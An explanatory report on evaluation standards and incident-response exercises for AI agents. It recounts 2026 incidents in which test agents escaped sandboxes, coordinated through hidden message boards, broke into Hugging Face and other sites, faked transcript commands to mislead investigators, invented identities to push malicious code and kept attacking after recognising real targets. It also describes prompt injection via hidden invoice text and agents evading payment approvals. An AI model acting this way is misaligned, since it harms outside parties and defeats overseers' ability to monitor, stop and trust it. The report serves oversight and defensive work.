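# Shared Evaluation Standards and Incident-Response Exercises for Deployed AI Agents

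## Deployed AI agents, how they fail, and what the two practices are

Shared evaluation standards and incident-response exercises are two practices for dealing with failures of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, over many steps, with limited human direction. A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if a person acts on it. An agent can act on its own mistake, for example by sending an email or moving money, and the person affected may never have heard of the agent. An evaluation standard is an agreed specification of how to test agents. In an incident-response exercise, people rehearse what they will do after an agent fails. Banks, power companies and the computer-security industry have long used both kinds of practice, but they are new for AI agents, and several of the definitions below date from 2026.

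### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to process invoices from its suppliers. The agent opens each invoice that arrives by email and compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note. If the figures match, it schedules the payment. If they don't, it writes to the supplier. A clerk looks only at the cases the agent flags.

The agent is built around a large language model, which the wholesaler most likely rents from the company that trained it. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. The harness and model work in a loop. The harness sends the model the invoice and the task, the model outputs a request to look up purchase order 4417, and the harness runs the search and sends back the result. This continues until the model outputs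 a message that the task is finished. The full record of a run (inputs, reasoning where available, tool calls and results) is called its trajectory.

The tools here are a mailbox, the accounting system and the bank's payment interface. Each requires a credential (a key or token that identifies the caller and determines what it may do). How much can go wrong depends heavily on these credentials, since a model that can only read invoices will at worst misread them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from five countries also tie the level of risk directly to the privileges an agent holds, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices is not such a task, but many firms will want to use agents for it.

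On a busy morning the harness may start forty instances of the agent, all running the same model and perhaps sharing one credential. Some systems also let an agent start sub-agents for parts of a task. Anyone who wants to stop the agent has to find every instance and sub-agent.

Different organisations are responsible for these parts. The developer builds the model, and the deployer, here the wholesaler, puts the agent to work. An affected party is anyone who did not choose to use the agent but is affected by its actions, such as a supplier who goes unpaid. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority", wording that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies to past incidents. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A software company that sells a finished invoice agent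 is therefore a provider even if someone else built the model.

None of these parties sees everything. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing agents back to the accounts behind them, when the deployer runs its own harness, the model supplier sees the calls to the model but not the harness or the tools, and an outsider sees only the agent's behavior, not the account behind it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga points out that if a vendor hosts the whole agent, the vendor holds the trajectory and the deployer keeps the audit logs of its own mail, cloud and identity systems. He puts particular weight on the logs of the systems that receive an agent's actions, because the agent does not write them.

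The power to intervene is just as scattered. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that deployers respond to an incident with steps such as disabling the application or containing the compromised connections, and providers with steps such as revoking access to the model, restricting what agents can do or rolling back to a known-safe version. The supplier can take none of these steps and can only contact someone else. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists further duties of the deployer: to assign human oversight, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control and, after a serious incident, inform first the provider and then the authorities.

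### How agents fail

The simplest failure is an honest mistake, where the agent stays within its task but gets it wrong. For example, it might overlook a decimal comma and pay a hundred times the amount due. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes one mundane cause, in which a rate limit stops a customer-support agent from looking up a customer's order history as it normally would, so it gives generic advice instead.

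An agent can also fail by acting outside its assigned scope, pursuing its task in a way nobody authorised. The invoice agent, told to clear the backlog by Friday, might split payments above €10,000 into smaller ones to avoid waiting for a manager. The six agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. Access rights alone are not enough to prevent such cases. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* observes that a legitimate account can have permission to use a tool even when the task does not cover every use of it. For example, a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order.

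Attackers can manipulate an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, a fraudster might hide a line in an invoice, in white text on a white page, that gives a new bank account for the payment. The model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may treat the line as an instruction. Ezell and colleagues cite an exploit in which malicious instructions in an email let security testers extract sensitive user data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Attackers can also compromise a tool the agent uses. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, someone compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's wide privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

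In misuse, the person instructing the agent is the source of the problem, as when an employee has it pay a company he secretly owns. Misuse is harder to distinguish from manipulation when the agent can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. It is unclear who is responsible for that. The candidates include the people who built the framework and gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, and the company whose training left the model vulnerable to this kind of escalation.

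Any of these failures can also come from a fault that many agents share. Thousands of deployers may build on the same model, so one fault in it can surface in all their agents in the same week. Ezell and colleagues class problems of training, standing instructions and harness code as system factors, and say these are responsible for "entire classes of incidents". One of their examples is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI hypothesized that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. If an update made its model too agreeable, the wholesaler's invoice agent might start accepting suppliers' explanations for wrong totals, and so might the agents of every competitor using the same model. Each deployer would see only a few odd payments of its own and have little reason to suspect the model.

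### What counts as an incident

At a workshop in May 2026, the US standards institute NIST proposed two categories of AI incident, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) describe in *AI Incident Management*. The first, "AI under attack", covers events that actually or imminently jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system without lawful authority, such as prompt injection, model theft or the poisoning of training data. The second, the AI-induced incident, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. It includes misuse and malfunctions ranging from invented facts to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by a route its designers did not want. Both are working definitions, but NIST has kept the split. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the institute is considering a Part A of its incident-response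 guidance for attacks on AI systems and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA defined a narrower term, "SI control incident", in voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that SI stands for super intelligence, the term that US agencies now use in place of AI under an executive order. NIST's centre for testing AI models, CAISI, has become CAISSI for the same reason. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures by which the operator defines the task or secures human oversight.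 The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives nearly the same definition. A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it, so the definition excludes anything caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. An agent that gets around its limits has caused a control incident if the breach was significant, even if it damaged nothing. The definitions apply to the invoice agent roughly as follows.

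| Failure | Example | Category of May 2026 | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Pays a hundred times the sum due | Malfunction | No: the agent kept to its limits |
| Action outside scope | Splits payments to avoid a manager's approval | Malfunction, if harm results | Yes, if significant |
| Hostile input | Pays into a new account because of hidden text in an invoice | AI under attack | No: an adversary directed it |
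| Misuse | Pays an employee's own company at his request | Misuse | No: the employee directed it |
| Shared fault | Accepts wrong totals at many firms after a model update | Malfunction | Depends on what the agents then do |

Nobody knows at the start which row applies. On the first morning, the wholesaler sees only a payment to an unfamiliar account, which could come from hidden text, a dishonest clerk or an agent acting on its own. Someone has to read the trajectory to find out, and by then the response should be well under way. Mitiga's co-founder considers the exclusion of prompt injection one of the document's blind spots for companies that end up as victims. He has a security firm to promote, but he seems right about the first few hours, since the victim has to stop the payments whatever the cause. The distinction matters later, in the investigation, because a filter against hidden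 text won't stop an agent from splitting payments unprompted.

### What each practice can find out

An evaluation standard specifies what to test, in what environment, and how to score and report the results. It is used to measure how often and how badly an agent fails. For the invoice agent, testers might give it several thousand prepared invoices, some with wrong totals and some with hidden instructions, then count the bad payments and add up their value.

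Even a good test of this kind has limits. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that testers mostly work in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can lead to different behaviour on different runs, and some models have detected that they were being tested. Tests can also miss rare failures. If 300 independent runs all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At 2,000 invoices a month, that could still mean about 20 bad payments.

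Some failures will still get through, and exercises test whether people can notice that an agent has gone wrong, stop it and repair the damage. The hard part is often containment, which means stopping the agent from acting further and cutting off its access. Another opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the suspension, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop had a similar worry, that isolating one machine may not be enough because an agent reaches many tools and services. Stopping too much is harmful as well. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns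 that organisations which fail to grasp the scope of an incident may suspend far more of their systems than they need to.

It is still unclear how much of this is new. The six agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, including for incident response, but NIST's workshop report says that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Both could be right, since the existing frameworks may still work overall even if particular steps fail. Rehearsing the steps can show which ones fail, and takes relatively few resources.

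### The ladder of exercises

Emergency planners commonly rank exercises by how much of the real response people carry out. In a seminar, the lowest rank, the wholesaler's finance staff only learn the plan and whom to call. In a tabletop exercise, they talk through their decisions as a fictional incident unfolds. At set moments a facilitator introduces new information, called an inject (at 10.40 a supplier in Turin rings to ask why she has received €90,000), and the players explain what they would do. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play of this sort about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Google's staff have a version they call the Wheel of Misfortune, and O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* recommends basing its scenarios on real incidents the team has been through.

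In live exercises, the level above the tabletop, people operate real systems and procedures instead of describing what they would do. A drill tests a single function, such as whether the person on duty can revoke the agent's payment credential within ten minutes. In a functional exercise, several teams carry out their parts of the response together, in real time, against a simulated incident. Finance and IT would work from their usual consoles, while a colleague on the phone might play the bank. A full-scale exercise includes the actual bank and developer, and everyone acts as they would in a real incident.

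Exercises cost more and are more likely to break something as they move from discussion to live operation, but they also reveal problems that discussion can't. A tabletop exercise may reveal that nobody knows who holds the payment credential. It takes a drill to discover that twelve of the forty instances carry on after the credential is removed, because a tool checked their permission only at start-up. After the exercise, the organisers write an after-action report that lists the findings and gives each corrective action an owner and a date.

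### Why share them

A company could test its agents and rehearse incidents on its own, but the results would be hard to use elsewhere. If one vendor reports that its agent completes 99% of tasks and another that its agent pays 97% of invoices correctly, a buyer learns almost nothing about which is safer. Incident reports are also hard to compare, and participants in NIST's workshop asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms. Sharing information also helps firms spot common failures, since a fault in a widely used model may look like bad luck to each firm until they compare incidents and see a pattern. Firms rarely do this now, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of information sharing about incidents among the obstacles to every kind of monitoring they studied.

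Some incidents involve more than one company. Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, by the count of Mitiga's co-founder, and about half reached an outside party. Apart from some cases of regular agentic use in Anthropic's October report, these come from training and evaluation, so they are weak evidence about agents in ordinary commercial use. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* makes the same caveat about the July and August disclosures. Incidents in commercial use can still involve several companies. To undo a bad payment, the wholesaler may need a trajectory from the vendor, a model fix from the developer and a reversal from the bank, and these organisations may never have dealt with one another under pressure. If the wholesaler rehearses alone, someone in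 the room has to play the developer's support desk and will probably respond faster than the real one would.

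## How the agent incidents of 2026 were found, stopped and reported

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI took another week to find out that they were its own. Reports on this and other agent incidents of 2026 contain enough dates to compare when the agents acted, who noticed, when someone stopped them, and when the people affected heard about it.

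### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have had no open route to the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the warnings back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried to get online through the internal server that supplied software packages. It failed, but within a week other agents were leaving each other notes on that server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

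On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The agents had gained administrator rights on the package server the day before, and they continued for another week, until their traffic took the server down late on 4 July. Responders then found the intrusion, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents were online again through a different flaw. Some of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the notes and the open route existed, and they soon rebuilt the message board in another form. The leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the first board or what it meant.

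Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert is probably the most instructive. The tool worked and the responders found the right source, but they seem to have regarded the agent's attacks as normal during a hacking test.

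On 11 July agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, using leaked user credentials and flaws in the platform's own software. They gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had also reported it to law enforcement, although the company could not say who was responsible. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

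OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face break-in after an alert about different activity. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring flagged odd activity in its research systems, where agents in later runs were gaining control of one machine after another. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role that day and told the public on 21 July.

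Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but found another version still running on 29 July. It also had to clean up what the agents had left behind, including 22 administrator accounts. On 19 July, agents based on another model had already used key material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access.

Some accounts say the attack lasted three days and others four and a half. Both figures fit Hugging Face's own timeline, which Dubach summarises. The first action Hugging Face could recover took place early on 9 July, on an outside machine the agents were using as a base. The agents entered production on 11 July and lost access on 13 July, so the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and they were inside Hugging Face on three of them. Accounts also differ on how long OpenAI took to recognise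 its own agents. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* counts roughly ten days from an escape around 9 July, but OpenAI's later chronology puts agents online on 8 July and the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, twelve days later.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, checked part of this account. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and remedies, so the dates of OpenAI's response rest mainly on the company's own statements. METR also found that agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, which could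 mislead investigators who have only the transcript. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such fakes, all on a small scale.

### Incidents that turned up in old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it told the two affected organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

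These agents were working in test networks that belonged to Irregular, a contractor that runs security evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other, so the agents did not have to break out of the test networks. They mostly treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise. In four runs, however, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on even after it had identified the target as real in its written reasoning.

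Anthropic's incidents are counted as either three or six because six runs hit three organisations. Four runs hit the same one, and the other two each hit a different one. Neither number covers everyone affected. In one run, the agent uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 systems ran it within about an hour. One system belonged to a security company, which is counted among the three organisations, but the owners of the other 14 are not. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package before Anthropic knew about it. The total has since risen, with *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reporting a fourth case in September.

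Irregular was testing models from OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic, according to *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), which criticises Irregular for not revealing the extent of the problem. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* (2026) reports that Irregular has promised a white paper. A contractor's mistake can evidently affect several developers, just as a fault in a shared model can.

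### An alarm at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after their release, had the fastest response on record. On the morning of 28 July, its security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's transcript within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

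Even so, the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The alert came from general network security. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on the code-sharing site GitHub and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

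AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 separate incidents, and calculating a failure rate from them would take more care with the design of the test. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, and they worked together to remove what the agents had left there. The removal mattered because one agent had posted instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents had followed them.

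Anthropic's own review of the case appeared in October. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the review found Mythos 5 "very difficult to shift" from the attack once it had begun, even after the model was told it was dealing with real people. Responders therefore have to be able to cut off an agent's access, because telling it to stop may not work.

### Governments that heard late

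On 18 June, an OpenAI model in training got into non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal while researching medicines online. OpenAI told the agency, Services Australia, 84 days later, on 10 September. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026) reports officials' assurances that the portal holds no individual medical information and that the underlying Medicare systems were safe. The article does not give the date on which OpenAI discovered the access, so it is unclear how much of the delay was a monitoring failure and how much was a failure to report a known incident, which would be worse.

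In other cases, outsiders detected the incidents. Transluce, a research lab, searched thousands of requests that passed through a public web-security service and found signs of agents probing websites as early as March. It dated failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada to 28 May and 9 June, and reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce could not confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had previously linked to the company's agents.

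The Associated Press also describes a smaller case at Anthropic. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on random web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October.

More notices will probably follow. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties and is reviewing its records in stages, starting with cases where its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. In *What Also Happened*, the blogger thezvi quotes this statement and accuses the company of delaying, though he grants that the number of cases is part of the reason. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are together examining tens of thousands of security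 incidents. Many of these will presumably turn out to be harmless. He credits OpenAI with responding much faster since the summer, including to another sandbox escape on 20 September.

### October and November

The autumn cases involved smaller operators. WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, lost customer contact details and sales conversations to an agent that a security researcher was testing. The researcher was using ARTEX, a free tool that plans and carries out simulated attacks largely on its own, and said that the agent had escaped an isolated environment. That claim is hard to assess because, as menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* points out, nobody has published how the agent got out. The agent first got into WorkOS's systems on 25 October. An employee noticed an unusual load on 30 October, after the bulk download had finished, according to Origo's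 *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). The researcher later came forward, and by 6 November a forensic firm had matched his records with the company's logs. WorkOS had left an internal tool open to the internet behind a guessable credential. It now runs ARTEX against its own systems, as Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports.

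In the same week, someone deliberately used ARTEX against Chainstack, a blockchain company. The attacker got in on 26 October, and Chainstack detected the intrusion and cut off access on 31 October, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026). The company in the accidental incident also took five days to notice.

*AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, describes three events in October in which agents under test at Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff, without reaching any private data. The test evaluated alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

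### The delays compared

In the table, the operator is whoever was running the agents. The days in brackets count from the first known action in each incident, and a dash marks a date missing from the accounts above.

| Incident | Agents acted | Affected party noticed | Operator noticed | Contained | Operator told affected party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July (2 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 13 July, by Hugging Face (2 days) | 20 July (9 days) |
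| Medicare portal | 18 June | — | — | — | 10 September (84 days) |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Two had not; third — | 23–24 July (about 3 months) | Tests stopped 23 July | 27 July (about 3 months); one not reached by 30 July |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Maintainer refused the code, date — | 28 July (3 days) | Within an hour of the alert | GitHub by 4 August (10 days at most) |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May, 9 June | — | Operator unconfirmed | — | Transluce did, 28 September (123 days) |
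| Philadelphia police site | 18 July | Marked as spam, date — | — | — | —; public 9 October (83 days) |
| WorkOS | From 25 October | 30 October (5 days) | — | — | By 6 November (12 days at most) |

Where the dates are known, operators stopped the main activity within hours of deciding that something was wrong. They lost far more time before that, either because nobody was watching or because the people who saw a warning did not think it was serious. An exercise that opened with the news that an agent had broken into another company would skip this earlier delay. OpenAI says that its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. An alert alone might not have been enough, since the people who received the June alert let the run continue.

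In the OpenAI and Irregular cases, the operators wrongly believed that their agents were isolated. AISI knew that its agents were online but underestimated what they would do there. In both situations, the operator had little reason to look for victims, and the victims often did not know to look for an agent. The table omits incidents that nobody noticed and no developer has searched for, so the true delays may well be longer. METR has documented 44 cases of agent misbehaviour at major developers, a wider category that includes faked results. It wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

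### What this says about agents in ordinary use

Most of these incidents happened during training or testing, as Carlson (2026) also notes in a November summary, *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*. They are therefore weak evidence of how often deployed agents will do the same. Many of the agents had instructions to hack something, and their developers or testers had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its agents did. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

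The cases are still relevant to deployment. The Medicare agent and the agents that Transluce traced were all looking up information. One group was trying to get a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library, and when normal requests failed, it sent seven probes for security flaws, apparently without success. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push agents towards this behaviour. An invoice agent will get such tasks too, for instance when it needs a delivery note that the supplier never issued.

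Detailed accounts of failures in ordinary use are rarer and less dramatic. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a configuration file. In ten sessions over three weeks, it read the whole file and so sent production passwords to an outside AI service. When the file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, it instead collected every credential stored in the computer's environment settings. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose own product uncovered the leak, and does not name the affected company. The assistant had permission to read the file, which may be why the leak went on so long. Nothing in the account suggests that it bypassed a security barrier.

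The shortage of reports about deployed agents is weak evidence that they behave better. Anthropic found its first three cases within two days because it held the transcripts of all 141,006 runs and had a reason to search them. A wholesaler whose vendor hosts the invoice agent would first have to suspect that something was wrong and then ask the vendor for the transcripts.

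## What a common evaluation of agents has to specify

The wholesaler could also ask its vendor for test results before it lets the agent pay anyone. Those results depend on many choices that testers don't always report. A common evaluation has to specify which failure it measures, the task and its environment, and the agent's harness and permissions. It also has to specify how hard testers try to draw out the agent's abilities, how they score a run, how many runs they make, how they handle cheating, how they isolate the test, and what they publish. Changing just one of these has made a large difference to the results of 2026 models.

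### The failure

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did very well in one test of whether agents stay within bounds and badly in another. OpenAI reported that in its own test Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI found the opposite order when it put the models in a simulation and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and argued from fake accounts against accurate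 security reviews.

Both results can be right, because the testers counted different things. Completing an attack takes skill, so a less skilled model can score zero on completed attacks however often it tries. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the older models did. Still, a standard should count attempts and completed attacks separately.

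The definition has to be precise enough that two people who read the same trajectory reach the same verdict. For example, the invoice agent might split a €12,000 payment in two so that neither half needs approval. The agent fails the test if an "unauthorised payment" is any payment that avoids a required approval, but not if it is only a payment to an account missing from the supplier register.

### The task and its environment

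SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding agents, shows how hard it is to write fair tasks. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real open-source project. The agent reads a report of a bug or missing feature and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Three engineers had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description had left out.

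That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. An agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. Small differences in score between the leading models were therefore weak evidence of which was better at coding.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Its automated review identified 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers identified 249. An agent that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, but frontier models had reached 80.3%. Some of the difference comes from tests lax enough to pass an incomplete fix, and more may come from copied or memorised solutions.

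Environments can be faulty too. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models took control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run. A badly configured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the simulated company also had no security team to respond to the attack. The result is still striking, but it overstates how easily the models would get into a well-defended firm.

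The instructions are part of the environment as well. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI acknowledging that nobody had explicitly told the agents in its live July tests what they must not do on the internet. In the later simulation, AISI tried a version that limited the scope to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions can't explain all of its behaviour.

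### The harness and the permissions

The harness made the largest difference in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, which also cost less. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

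OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with the previous model. People nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The technology site TNW printed that comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the standard harness for both models, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

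ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because a shared harness allows a fair comparison between models, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The wholesaler needs a third score, from the harness its vendor sells. A common evaluation could reasonably require one run in a reference harness and another in the product's own harness.

The evaluation also has to specify what the agent can access. The ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' records of past code changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports second-hand on an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. When Cursor sealed those records and restricted internet access, the score of Anthropic's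 Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Testers must also decide what happens when an agent asks for permission. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Testing how Astra responds to a clear no would be useful, and may be more relevant to a firm whose managers are supposed to approve large payments.

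### How hard testers try

Agents can do more with a larger budget, better tools or a more helpful prompt. AISI has shown that raising the usual caps on computing changes agents' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. In its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI allowed models up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) on easier hacking challenges and 50 million on harder ones. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. With a cap of 50 million, at least half of those runs would probably have failed, and AISI would have reported a success rate below 50% instead of 100%.

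A low budget makes a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. Testers who want to know the worst an agent could do should therefore set a high budget and switch off its safeguards, as AISI did in both the Zero Energy test and the supply-chain simulation. The wholesaler cannot learn from those results how the product behaves with its safeguards on, and OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to block such attacks. To find out how reliably the invoice agent pays the right sum, testers should give it the budget and safeguards it will have at work. A standard has to specify whether a result describes the worst an agent could do or how it behaves under working conditions.

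### Scoring the whole run

Many hacking tests hide a string of characters, called a flag, in a system and award a point if the agent finds it. This makes grading easy, but an agent that completes nine of ten steps gets the same zero as one that does nothing. A speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* points out that such pass-or-fail results make progress hard to measure.

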